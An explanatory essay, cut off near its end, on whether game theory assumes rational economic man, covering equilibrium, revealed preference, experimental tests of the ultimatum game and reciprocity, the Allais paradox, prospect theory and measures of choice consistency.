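# Does Game Theory Need Rational Agents? What Its Models Assume and What Behavioural Evidence Shows

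## Games, equilibrium and economic man

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what all of them do. Chess, elections, wage bargaining and arms races all have this structure, and economists, political scientists and biologists use the theory. Introductions to it usually describe the players as rational. Economics already had a model of a rational person in *homo economicus*, or economic man, who has consistent preferences, faultless reasoning and purely selfish aims. Experimenters have had real people play the theorists' games since 1950, and the players often do not act as economic man would. Many readers of those experiments conclude that game theory has failed. Judging that conclusion requires knowing what a game-theoretic model contains and which parts of it, if any, concern rationality.

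### Two small games

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs. A strategy is a complete plan for every situation the player might face during play. In a game where everyone moves once and at the same time, a strategy is a single action. A payoff is a number that represents how a player ranks an outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes, and it need not be an amount of money. *Philosophy of Game Theory* (Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen, 2010) describes the usual convention that payoffs include everything that may affect a player's choice except her beliefs. Someone who cares about her opponent's welfare should therefore have payoffs that reflect that concern, though economists still argue over what the numbers represent.

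The most famous game is the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* it looks like this, Row's payoff standing first in each cell and Column's second:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting either way. A strategy strictly dominates another if it does better against everything the other players might do, and the worse strategy is called dominated. Cooperating is dominated here for both players.

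In most games, a player has to weigh possibilities. The expected payoff of a strategy is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Suppose Row thinks Column will cooperate with probability 0.8. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting has 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff given what the player believes the others will do. In this game, defecting is the best response to every belief, because its expected payoff is higher by exactly 1 whatever probability Row assigns to Column cooperating.

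A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. Holt and Roth (2004) explain in *The Nash equilibrium* that if all the players announced their strategies at once, nobody would want to reconsider. Mutual cooperation fails this test because each player would rather switch and collect 3. Mutual defection is the only pair of choices that passes, although both players would be better off with 2 than with 1. The game began as an experiment that the mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran at the Rand Corporation in January 1950 to show that equilibrium need not predict behaviour well. Albert Tucker, John Nash's thesis adviser, saw the payoffs on a blackboard there and made up the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Holt and Roth report that players in that experiment and in a great many since have often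 managed to cooperate at least to some degree.

Beliefs matter much more in matching pennies. Two players each show one side of a coin. Row wins if the sides match and Column wins if they differ. In the standard version every win is worth 1 and every loss −1. Now change one number, so that Row gets 3 instead of 1 when both coins show heads:

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
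| Row shows heads | 3, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row shows tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In every cell, the loser would rather have shown the other side, so no cell passes the announcement test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains that players randomise because a player whose choice the opponent can predict will lose. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each available action.

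To find the equilibrium, let q be the probability that Column shows heads. Row's expected payoff from heads is 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1, and from tails it is −q + (1 − q) = 1 − 2q. If either were larger, Row would show that side every time and Column would exploit it. So in equilibrium the two are equal: 4q − 1 = 1 − 2q, which gives q = 1/3. Now let p be the probability that Row shows heads. Column's expected payoff is 1 − 2p from heads and 2p − 1 from tails, and these are equal at p = 1/2. Row shows heads half the time, Column shows heads one time in three, and the expected payoffs are 1/3 for Row and 0 for Column.

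The extra prize is Row's, yet Row plays just as in the ordinary game and Column changes, which is not what most people would first guess. If Row chased the prize and showed heads 60 per cent of the time, Column would always show tails. At q = 1/3 both sides of the coin earn Row the same, so nothing in Row's own payoffs favours tossing a fair coin over showing heads every time. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen count this among the grave problems with interpreting mixed strategies as deliberate randomising. On one alternative interpretation, the probabilities are the shares of a population using each action.

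Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. The proof takes less than a page. One set of strategies, with one for each player, "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the second. Where two responses are equally good, so is any mixture of them, and best responses remain best responses in the limit as the strategies they respond to gradually change. A theorem of the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani then guarantees that some set of strategies counters itself, which makes it an equilibrium. Neither the definition nor the proof contains any claim about what players think or how they would reach an equilibrium. A game can also have more than one equilibrium. Two people who want to meet, and do not mind at which of two cafés,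 have an equilibrium at each.

### Where economic man came from

Economic man is about a century older than these games. John Stuart Mill, in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy* (1844), argued that political economy treats man "solely as a being who desires to possess wealth" and who can judge which means will get it. He allowed only two competing motives, dislike of work and the wish to enjoy luxuries now. No economist, he added, was "ever so absurd as to suppose that mankind are really thus constituted". The assumption let economists study one cause at a time, much as geometry supposes a line without breadth, and then correct the result for other motives.

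The name came later, from sceptics. The American economist Francis Amasa Walker wrote of the "economic man" in 1874, mildly criticising Mill. The French economist Claudio Jannet used *homo economicus* in 1878 to deny that such a person had ever existed. According to Persky's *The Ethology of Homo Economicus* (1995), Mill's early critics portrayed the figure as caring only about accumulating money, whereas Mill's own version also wanted leisure, luxury and sexual relations. By the end of the century mathematical economists had adopted the figure and redefined him as someone who maximises his total satisfaction.

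The mathematician von Neumann and the economist Morgenstern then placed economic man in games against opponents. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), they hoped to show that the typical problems of economic behaviour are "strictly identical with the mathematical notions of suitable games of strategy". For convenience, they kept something close to his old motive by assuming that everyone in the economy is after money, and they described their attitude to the whole question of utility as "mainly opportunistic". Their firmest results covered two-person games in which one side gains what the other loses. For games with more players, they reasoned about coalitions. Nash dropped the restriction on payoffs and let any number of players decide separately. Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, regards this as the step that turned economics from a science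 of material goods into an analysis of incentives in all social institutions.

### What "rational" bundles together

A player can be rational in at least three senses, and economic man is rational in all three. His preferences are consistent, meaning that he can rank any two outcomes, and if he prefers A to B and B to C, he prefers A to C. His beliefs about the other players are correct, and he plays a best response given those beliefs. He is also self-interested, ranking outcomes only by what he himself gets.

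A player can have consistent preferences without being selfish, and can be both consistent and selfish without being right about the other player. Suppose the numbers in the changed pennies game are dollars and Column is a child who shows tails three times in four. A Row who wants money should show tails, which earns 50 cents a round on average, while heads earns nothing. Ruth plays Row and wants the child to win. She has noticed the child's habit, so she shows heads, and the child wins three rounds in four. Her preferences are consistent, her belief is right and her action is the best one for her purpose, but she is not selfish. Omar plays Row and wants only dollars. He wrongly assumes that the child shows each side half the time, in which case heads would earn him an average of a dollar a round and tails nothing. He therefore shows heads too, and someone watching would see him and Ruth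 make the same choice.

A player's preferences can also be inconsistent. Suppose Nina gets coffee if both coins show heads, tea if both show tails, and juice if they differ. She prefers coffee to tea, tea to juice, and juice to coffee. Even if she is entirely self-interested and knows the child's habits perfectly, no payoffs can represent her preferences, because coffee's number would have to be larger than tea's, tea's larger than juice's, and juice's larger than coffee's. Without payoffs there are no expected payoffs, so "best response" has no meaning for her. Best-responding in the game theorist's sense therefore requires consistent preferences, though a player with consistent preferences may still fail to best-respond. Nothing in the definitions of payoff or equilibrium requires self-interest.

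### Advice and prediction

Mill distinguished science, whose language is "This is", from art, whose language is "Do this". Game theorists use equilibrium both to describe how people play and to recommend how they should play, and evidence against one use is not automatically evidence against the other.

The case for equilibrium as advice is that someone advising all the players at once could recommend nothing else. Holt and Roth point out that under any other set of recommendations, at least one player would do better to ignore his advice while the rest followed theirs. The case is much weaker when advising only one player. Against the child who favours tails, Row would earn 25 cents a round by playing the equilibrium strategy of tossing a fair coin, and twice that by always showing tails.

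As a prediction, equilibrium means that people will actually play it, or something close to it. One reason to expect this is that perfect reasoners could work out the advice to play it for themselves and would then follow it. Holt and Roth give another reason, which is that players adjust to one another over time and may stop adjusting when they reach an equilibrium. This second reason does not require perfect reasoners, and biologists apply it to animals. If two people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, their behaviour is evidence against the prediction, but it does not show that cooperating was good advice, at least if the numbers in the table really are their payoffs.

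Myerson concedes that experiments regularly find inconsistent and foolish behaviour, but he argues that an economist looking for faults in an institution should still assume that people are perfectly rational. If the people in the model are foolish and things go badly, the economist cannot tell whether the rules need reform or the people need education. This is a good reason to study economic man even if he does not exist, but it does not help predict what actual people will do.

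### The argument from economic man

The case against game theory as a science of behaviour is short enough to set out in full:

Premise 1: Game theory describes what economic man would do.

Premise 2: People are not economic men.

Conclusion: Game theory fails as a model of economic behaviour.

Hardly anyone disputes Premise 2 when "economic man" means all three assumptions together. Mill did not believe such a person existed, and Myerson does not either. But the conclusion requires Premise 1 to mean that game theory describes *only* what economic man would do, and a model that fits economic man may fit other kinds of player too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player with wildly mistaken beliefs about his partner still defects, because defecting is the best response to any belief. A player who cares about his partner, however, may well cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma for money. In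 matching pennies, mistaken beliefs alone can make the prediction wrong. The objection therefore has to name the assumption that people violate and show that the prediction in question depends on it.

Mill expected his assumption to yield an approximation, better in some areas of life than in others, and laboratory results are similarly uneven. Holt and Roth describe many experimental games in which behaviour quickly converges to equilibrium, and many others in which equilibrium predicts behaviour poorly however long people play. Premise 2 is true of the people in both kinds of game, so it cannot by itself explain why the theory predicts well in one and badly in the other.

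## What the payoff numbers stand for

Whether game theory describes only economic man, as the argument against it requires, depends on what the numbers in a game's table stand for. Experimenters who stage a prisoner's dilemma pay the players money. The money or goods that an outcome gives a player are her material payoff, whatever she thinks of them. Let the numbers in the earlier table be dollars:

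| Dollars | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | $2, $2 | $0, $3 |
| Row defects | $3, $0 | $1, $1 |

Now suppose that both players dislike taking $3 from someone who cooperated, and dislike it exactly as much as they would dislike losing $2. Otherwise they care only about their own dollars. With one unit of payoff per dollar, their payoffs are:

| Payoffs | Column cooperates | Column defects |
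|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Row defects | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting dominates in dollars but not in payoffs. If Row thinks Column will cooperate with probability q, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2q and defecting always has a payoff of 1, so Row should cooperate when q is above one half. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria of this game. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen use the same numbers for the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a deer only together but either can catch a hare alone.

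When these two players cooperate, they are not choosing a dominated strategy, because dominance depends on payoffs. Their game is a prisoner's dilemma in money but a stag hunt in payoffs. The economist Jörgen Weibull treats it as an empirical question whether people in such an experiment prefer exploiting a cooperator to cooperating with him, and so whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma at all. Payoffs can represent selfish preferences but don't have to, so as far as self-interest goes, Premise 1 is false in the sense that the argument needs.

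If this defence lets a theorist rewrite the payoffs whenever people do something unexpected, no behaviour can count against the theory, and its predictions are empty.

### Reading payoffs off choices

Many economists answer the emptiness charge with revealed preference, the practice of inferring a person's preferences only from her choices. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938 to remove unobservable quantities from the theory of consumer demand. If a shopper takes an apple when she could have had a pear, the economist gives the apple the larger number without asking how she feels about either fruit.

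The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticised this approach in *Rational Fools* (1977). He argued that if a person's utility is only a summary of her choices, anyone who chooses consistently appears to maximise her own utility, egoists and altruists alike, in an "enchanted world of definitions". He distinguished two motives that the definition lumps together. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, your wish to stop it is sympathy, and you will feel better if it stops. If knowing about it does not make you feel worse, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, your motive is commitment. Acting on a commitment can leave you worse off, so choices made from commitment do not show what is good for you.

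The game theorist Ken Binmore, who defends revealed preference in games, replied that sympathy and commitment both belong in the payoffs. According to Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, Binmore separates modelling a game, when the payoffs are set, from analysing it, when they can't be changed. This is a good reply if the aim is prediction. It doesn't answer Sen's point about welfare, because once payoffs include both sympathy and commitment, a larger payoff no longer means that the player is better off.

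Binmore finds the payoffs by turning the game into two decisions for one person. The theorist first tells Row that Column has cooperated and observes what Row does. If Row defects, the theorist assigns a higher payoff to defecting against a cooperator than to cooperating with one. The theorist then tells Row that Column has defected and assigns those payoffs in the same way. If Row defects both times, his choice does not depend on what he knows about Column's move, so a consistent Row will also defect when he knows nothing about it. Binmore considers it nonsense to say that Row defects *because* the payoff is higher, since the payoff is higher only because the theorist has learned that Row defects.

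The philosopher Daniel Hausman raised two objections to interpreting payoffs in this way. The first, in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), is that it leaves no role for beliefs. Suppose that Row, in the second table, likes mutual cooperation best but defects because he expects Column to defect. An economist who reads Row's preferences off that choice will wrongly conclude that he ranks defecting above cooperating. Row's choice depended on both his preferences and his expectation, so payoffs that simply recorded it would already include the expectation. Binmore's procedure largely avoids this problem because it uses choices Row makes when he knows Column's move, and his beliefs still matter when he does not know it. In the second table, Row cooperates if he knows Column will cooperate and defects if he knows Column will defect, but this does not determine what he will do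 when he is unsure.

Lehtinen objects that a player who already knows the other's move is no longer in the original game. If choices that never arise in the game count as evidence, he argues, we could also ask Row to choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and even a selfish Row would pick mutual cooperation. He agrees that players in a true prisoner's dilemma should defect, but he denies that this is true by definition. His reason is the ordinary one, that defecting has the higher expected payoff whatever a player believes the other will do.

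Hausman's second objection is harder to answer. Some of the choices that would reveal a player's preferences cannot occur, inside the game or outside it. In one of his examples, Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, who would then accept or refuse. His decision depends on how he ranks being accepted, being refused and never asking. But he can never choose between being accepted and being refused, because that choice is Elizabeth's. The same problem arises in most games with more than one move. The first player chooses a branch, not a final outcome, and the second chooses only among the outcomes on that branch.

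A defender can say that payoffs describe what Darcy *would* choose if the choice were his. Lehtinen accepts such payoffs but adds that nobody can then claim to have observed them. As Hausman later put it, an economist who moves from actual to hypothetical choices has given up the ideal of relying only on what can be observed. Revealed preference was supposed to answer the charge that game theory is empty by tying payoffs to evidence, but in many games that evidence does not exist.

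Binmore concedes that the method can make a prediction empty. Backward induction solves a game by working out the last move first and reasoning back to the beginning. He observed in 1996 that, at least in a finite game where everyone sees all earlier moves, a theorist who may choose the payoffs after seeing how people played can reconcile any behaviour with backward induction. The simplest way is to give every outcome the same payoff, so that no move is a mistake. A test therefore needs payoffs fixed beforehand.

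### What an experimenter controls

Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, bases his argument on this requirement. He distinguishes a game protocol from a game. The protocol consists of the rules (who moves when, with what options and what information) and the material payoffs, and the game also includes the players' preferences. He notes that experimenters specify the protocol with great care but usually just assume the preferences.

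His example is a small version of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Here the proposer has only two options. He can split $100 equally, which ends the matter, or he can propose $90 for himself and $10 for the responder, who may then accept or refuse. If both players want only money, the responder accepts $10 and the proposer, foreseeing this, offers it. Experimenters found that many proposers offer much more and that many responders refuse small shares, and they at first took this as a refutation of the equilibrium prediction. Weibull lists what the prediction assumes:

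1. The responder would rather accept the $10 than refuse it.
2. The responder acts on her preferences.
3. The proposer knows that 1 and 2 hold, or thinks it likely enough.
4. The proposer would rather have his lopsided offer accepted than split equally.
5. The proposer acts on his knowledge and preferences.

The experiments show that at least one of the five assumptions is false, and there was already good reason to doubt the first. A responder who would rather have nothing than accept $10 is acting on her preferences when she refuses it.

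The protocol can end in three ways: an equal split, an accepted lopsided offer or a refused one. If neither player is indifferent between any two of these outcomes, each can rank them in six ways, so the same rules and money can produce 36 different games. Working backward through each game gives the equal split as the predicted result in 18 of them and the accepted lopsided offer in only nine. For example, a proposer who cares only about money should split equally if he knows that the responder will refuse $10. An equal split in the laboratory may therefore be evidence for the equilibrium prediction of the game that the two people were really playing.

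Weibull proposes that experimenters find out people's preferences before the game. They would ask each person to rank the possible courses of play, show everyone the others' rankings, and let them revise until nobody wants to change. People who expect to play afterwards have a reason to lie, since a responder gains by pretending she would refuse $10. One remedy he suggests is to let each person play against computer copies of the others, programmed with the preferences those others reported. He conjectured that the great majority would then play as the theory predicts in a game as simple as this one, but that many would not in slightly more complicated games.

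The economists Castillo, Cross and Freer showed that a test does not always require full knowledge of people's preferences. In *Nonparametric Utility Theory in Strategic Settings*, they assumed only that a person likes any change that raises her own payoff at least as much as it raises the others'. This assumption can fail because it rules out some behaviour in ultimatum games, whatever people believe about each other. In their experiment, 94 per cent of proposers made choices that fitted it or came arbitrarily close. This is a fair answer to the charge of emptiness, although so mild an assumption leaves a great deal of behaviour unpredicted.

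Hausman (2005), in *'Testing' game theory*, suggests that experimenters instead assume the theory and use people's behaviour to learn which game they are playing. That is a reasonable way to study motives, but, as Lehtinen points out, the same observations cannot then test the theory. Binmore's standard for such inferences is that a payoff function fitted to one experiment should predict what the same people do in other games and once they have experience.

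### Kindness that depends on the alternatives

The philosopher Francesco Guala argues that some motives cannot go into the payoffs, contrary to the defence given so far. In *Has Game Theory Been Refuted?* (2005; published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2006), he answers the question in the title "Yes, five years ago, but nobody has noticed." He thinks that the familiar experiments on the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game did not refute the theory, but he also rejects the view that it is mere mathematics and cannot be refuted. His case concerns reciprocity, which means being kind to those who have been kind to you and unkind to those who have not.

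Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen reconstruct the argument that reciprocity cannot be put into the payoffs. Whether an action is kind depends on what else the person could have done: an offer of $10 is mean if the alternative was $50 and generous if the alternative was nothing. To include reciprocity, the theorist must therefore describe the outcome as something like "receiving $10 from someone who could have given me $50". But the proofs that there are payoffs that can be used to calculate expected payoffs assume that a person has preferences over every act, including any combination of outcomes and states of the world. In a game, the states of the world include the other player's moves. So the person must have a preference about an act that yields "receiving $10 from someone who could have given me $50" when the other player did give $50, which is impossible. The outcome also includes a description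 of the other player's choice, which may itself respond to the person's own choice, so the description never ends. If reciprocity cannot go into the payoffs, the theory implies that it does not affect how people play, but experiments show that it does.

The evidence came from several teams around 2000. Weibull reports that Armin Falk and colleagues ran small ultimatum games in which they changed only the other offer the proposer could have made. This changed how willing responders were to refuse the same lopsided offer. In Weibull's example, responders who would refuse $10 when the proposer could have offered an equal split would be more willing to accept it if the proposer's only alternative had been to keep everything.

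Weibull draws a different conclusion from the same experiments. He argues that standard theory allows payoffs to depend on the whole course of play, not just on the money at the end. The proposer's alternatives are fixed in any one protocol, so a responder who resents the lopsided offer has a higher payoff for refusing it. The experiments undermine the habit of transferring payoffs from one game to another. Weibull guesses that someone offered $10 for herself and $90 for a stranger will usually accept if the only alternative is nothing for either. Many people refuse the same $10 when a proposer has just passed over an equal split. A theorist who analyses the last decision of a game by itself may therefore be analysing a different game.

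Under Weibull's answer, the theory still applies to any single game, provided that people can rank lotteries over whole courses of play. But it predicts less, because payoffs measured in one game are a poor guide to payoffs in the next without an account of how the available alternatives affect preferences. Guala's argument is strongest against theorists who want both to include every motive in the payoffs and to use the same payoffs across games.

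### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

Psychological game theory provides one such account by changing the definition of a game. In *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (1989), John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti let a player's payoff depend on what everyone does and on what she believes, including what she believes about other people's beliefs.

Suppose Ana can leave a waiter $5 or nothing. She likes money, but each dollar she thinks he expects and doesn't get causes her guilt that is as bad for her as losing $1.50. If she thinks he expects $5, leaving nothing is as bad for her as losing $7.50, so she tips. If she thinks he expects nothing, she feels no guilt about leaving nothing, so she keeps the money. Her payoff from leaving nothing is therefore −7.50 under one belief and 0 under the other, so no single number can represent it. In a psychological equilibrium,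 each player best-responds and all beliefs, including beliefs about beliefs, are correct. This game has one equilibrium in which the waiter expects a tip and gets it, and another in which he expects none and gets none.

The economist Matthew Rabin applied the idea to reciprocity in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993). He measures a player's kindness by comparing what she gives the other player with the midpoint of what she could reasonably have given, so the alternatives enter the calculation. In the prisoner's dilemma with dollars, cooperating has a kindness of ½ and defecting −½. A player's payoff is her money plus the other's kindness multiplied by one plus her own kindness. If every entry in the dollar table is multiplied by a stake s, then against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 2s + ½ × 1½ = 2s + 0.75 and defecting is worth 3s + ½ × ½ = 3s + 0.25, so cooperating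 is a best response as long as s is no more than one half. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −½ × 1½ = −0.75 and defecting is worth s − ½ × ½ = s − 0.25, so defecting is always better. At low stakes, the game between people who reciprocate therefore has two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, as in the table at the start of this section. At high stakes only mutual defection remains.

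The prisoner's dilemma is a simple case for Rabin's model because the kindness scores depend only on what the players do, so for each stake one could write the results in an ordinary payoff table. In other games, an ordinary table is not enough, because how kind an action is depends on what the person who took it expected the other to do. Guala argued against the standard theory, in which payoffs attach to outcomes, so Rabin's model avoids his argument more than it refutes it. The model is more realistic but has more equilibria, and experimenters who use it need to know what people believe about one another's beliefs as well as what they want.

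Weibull describes a related difficulty that the psychological theorists' method does not remove. A coin toss decides which of two people will divide $100, either equally or 90 to 10 in his own favour. Each wants to be generous if the other is generous and selfish if the other is selfish. The pair can then be consistently described as either two generous people or two selfish people, so one protocol corresponds to two games. If a younger sibling wants whatever the elder wants, and the elder wants to be different, there may be no consistent description of their preferences and therefore no game.

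### Mindless and mindful economics

The use of beliefs, guilt and reported rankings raises the question of what counts as evidence about an economic model. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave the most restrictive answer in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, which circulated in 2005. They were responding to economists who hoped to use brain scans and psychological measurements to improve or overturn standard theory. They argued that economic models do not describe what happens in the brain, so discoveries about the brain cannot refute them. In their view, saying that someone maximises utility means only that her choices are consistent. Psychology may suggest a new model to an economist, but the model should be judged only by its predictions about choices.

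Colin Camerer, one of the economists they had in mind, answered in *The Case for Mindful Economics* (2008). He held that the mechanisms behind choices are evidence too, because knowing them helps economists predict choices in new circumstances. In one of his experiments, with Eric Johnson and other colleagues, people bargained over several rounds on a computer that recorded which information they looked at. Weibull cites the result as hard evidence that many never considered the later rounds when they made their first offer. A generous first offer could come from a taste for fairness or from a failure to look ahead, and economists cannot tell which from the offer alone. The difference matters for prediction because teaching people to look ahead should change only the offers of those who had failed to do so.

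Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that an economist can teach people to look ahead and then observe what they choose, without recording where they look. That is right whenever someone has already thought of the experiment and can afford to run it. But their rule that only choices count as evidence is least convincing for games, where people often cannot make the choices that would settle the payoffs. A proposer cannot choose between having an offer accepted and having it refused, because the responder decides, so Weibull has to ask him how he ranks the two. If economists applied the rule strictly, they would have to discard such reports, although these are among the few ways to fix payoffs before the game begins.

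## Whether people choose consistently

Weibull's bargaining example needed only a ranking of three outcomes. Matching pennies needs more, because a player whose opponent randomises is choosing between lotteries. The earlier equilibrium calculation used the probability-weighted average of the payoffs, which describes a player only if she ranks lotteries by that average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out the conditions her preferences must meet for this to be true.

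### The axioms and Allais's lotteries

Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2018), in *Rationality in Economics*, set out the conditions as axioms. Apart from preferring the best outcome to the worst, a person must satisfy four:

- Order: she can compare any two lotteries, and her rankings never run in a circle as Nina's did.
- Continuity: for every lottery, some mixture of the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good to her.
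- Independence: if she prefers one lottery to another, she still prefers it after someone mixes the same third lottery into both, in the same proportion.
- Reduction: she cares about the final chance of each outcome and not about how many stages of drawing lead to it.

If she satisfies them all, there are payoffs for the outcomes such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected payoff. Her choices determine those payoffs, except for the zero point and the unit, which can be set freely. For example, if getting nothing has a payoff of 0 and $5 million has a payoff of 1, and she is indifferent between a sure $1 million and a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of $5 million and a 10 per cent chance of nothing, then $1 million has a payoff of 0.9.

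Independence is the axiom that has caused the most trouble. The French economist Maurice Allais found the best-known violation in 1952 and published it the next year, as Mongin (2018) recounts. In a common modern version, a person will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. She chooses between lotteries A and B, and then, separately, between C and D:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
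| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A and then D, which violates independence. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D, so under independence anyone who prefers A should also prefer C, and anyone who prefers B should also prefer D. If winning nothing has a payoff of 0, preferring A to B means that 0.11 times the payoff of $1 million exceeds 0.10 times the payoff of $5 million. Preferring D to C means the opposite, so no payoffs fit both preferences.

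The statistician Leonard Savage, who had his own axioms for decisions under uncertainty, at first chose A and D. After arranging the prizes by ticket, he decided that D had been a mistake. Allais thought choosing A and D was perfectly reasonable, and economists still disagree about who was right.

Researchers also disagree about how common the Allais paradox is. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, pooled 81 experiments and called the paradox fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when experimenters present each lottery as a single list of probabilities. Other designs reverse it. However, the paradox persists with real money. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, found more departures from expected utility when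 they raised the stakes.

### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe choices like these and revised it in 1992. A person in their theory values gains and losses from a reference point, usually what she has now, and she weights probabilities unevenly. With their 1992 estimates, the value of a gain x is x^0.88, and the value of a loss of x is −2.25 × x^0.88. The weight on a probability p of a gain is

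w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61).

The probability weighting function turns a 1 per cent chance into a weight of 0.055 and a 99 per cent chance into 0.912, so going from impossible to 1 per cent, or from 99 per cent to certain, changes the weight by much more than 0.01. This produces a fourfold pattern, in which people value small chances of a gain above their expected value and large chances below it, and do the reverse for losses.

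Kahneman and Tversky tested their own version of Allais's problem. The first choice was between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The sure amount has a value of 2,400^0.88, about 943. In the lottery, 2,500 has a value of 978 and a weight of w(0.33) = 0.334. The weight on 2,400 is the weight on the chance of getting at least that much, minus the weight on 2,500, which is w(0.99) − w(0.33) = 0.577. The lottery is therefore worth 0.334 × 978 + 0.577 × 943, about 871, so the theory predicts that people will choose the sure amount. In the experiment, 82 per cent did.

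The second choice was between a 33 per cent chance of 2,500 and a 34 per cent chance of 2,400. The theory's formulas value these options at 327 and 320, so it predicts that people will choose the larger prize, as 83 per cent did. The same formulas do badly on Allais's problem, where the prizes are in millions. They make B about one and a half times as valuable as A, so they wrongly predict B for people who choose A. Prospect theory can account for the paradox, but a particular set of parameter estimates may not produce it in every case.

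The original choices replicate well. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) gave Kahneman and Tversky's questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and amounts to suit each place. They report in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* that 94 per cent of the items and 12 of the 13 comparisons between items replicated, though some effects were smaller than in 1979. This is strong evidence that the pattern of answers is real, but it can't show why people answer that way.

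The size of loss aversion, the extra weight people give to losses, is less settled. Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25 means that a person needs a chance of winning well over $20 to accept an equal chance of losing $10. Brown, Imai, Vieider and Camerer collected 607 estimates for their *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024) and got an average just under 2. In *A Meta-analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts* (first circulated in 2018), Walasek, Mullett and Stewart re-estimated the number from the choices in earlier experiments and got about 1.3. At that figure, a gain of about $13 or $14 would offset an equally likely $10 loss.

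Some evidence suggests that many people's choices can be explained without a separate weight on losses. *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* reports an experiment in which each person made 100 choices involving gains, losses or both. Almost everyone's choices fitted either expected utility or rank-dependent utility, which reweights probabilities as prospect theory does but has no reference point. The majority fitted rank-dependent utility. The evidence against independence is therefore stronger than the evidence for a large and universal aversion to loss.

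### Consistency as a matter of degree

A yes-or-no test of an axiom does not distinguish small violations from large ones. Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman measured how far people fall short of consistent choice in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014). They gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 budgets each. Participants divided each budget between two accounts, and the computer then paid out one of the two, chosen with equal probability. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from one budget to the next.

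Suppose Eva's first budget buys at most 100 tokens in account X or 50 in account Y, and she takes 20 in X and 40 in Y. Her second budget buys at most 50 in X or 100 in Y, and she takes 40 in X and 20 in Y. At the first budget's prices, her second choice would have used only 80% of her money, yet she turned it down. The same is true of her first choice at the second budget's prices, so each choice appears better than the other.

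The economist Sydney Afriat's index is the largest fraction to which every budget can be cut so that such contradictions disappear. If Eva's budgets are cut to 80 per cent, neither would buy what she chose under the other with money left over, so her score is 0.8. Perfect consistency scores 1. The Dutch average was 0.88, so the budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average. Scores were higher among younger people, men, and people with more education or income. Among people with similar incomes and education, a score one standard deviation higher went with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth.

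A high score does not necessarily mean that someone chooses sensibly. Someone who puts everything into X every time scores 1, even when Y would pay twice as much at the same odds, because "as much X as possible" is a consistent aim. The test requires a stable ranking but not independence. It does not require selfishness either, since people can give money away consistently. In *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making* (2016), Carvalho, Meier and Wang gave tasks of this kind to low-income Americans, randomly assigning them to be surveyed just before or just after payday. They found no difference in the quality of the two groups' decisions, so a temporary shortage of cash does not seem to explain the differences in scores.

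### Preferences or difficulty

If Eva understood the screen and liked what she chose, an economist should look for unusual preferences. If she couldn't do the arithmetic, her choices are weak evidence of what she wants. The economist Ryan Oprea tried to separate these explanations for anomalies in choices under risk in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (2024). He described each lottery as 100 boxes of money, for example 90 boxes with $25 and 10 with nothing. In the lottery, the participant gets the contents of one box drawn at random. In its "mirror", she gets the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. Anyone who understands the mirror and prefers more money to less should value it at $22.50, whatever her taste for risk.

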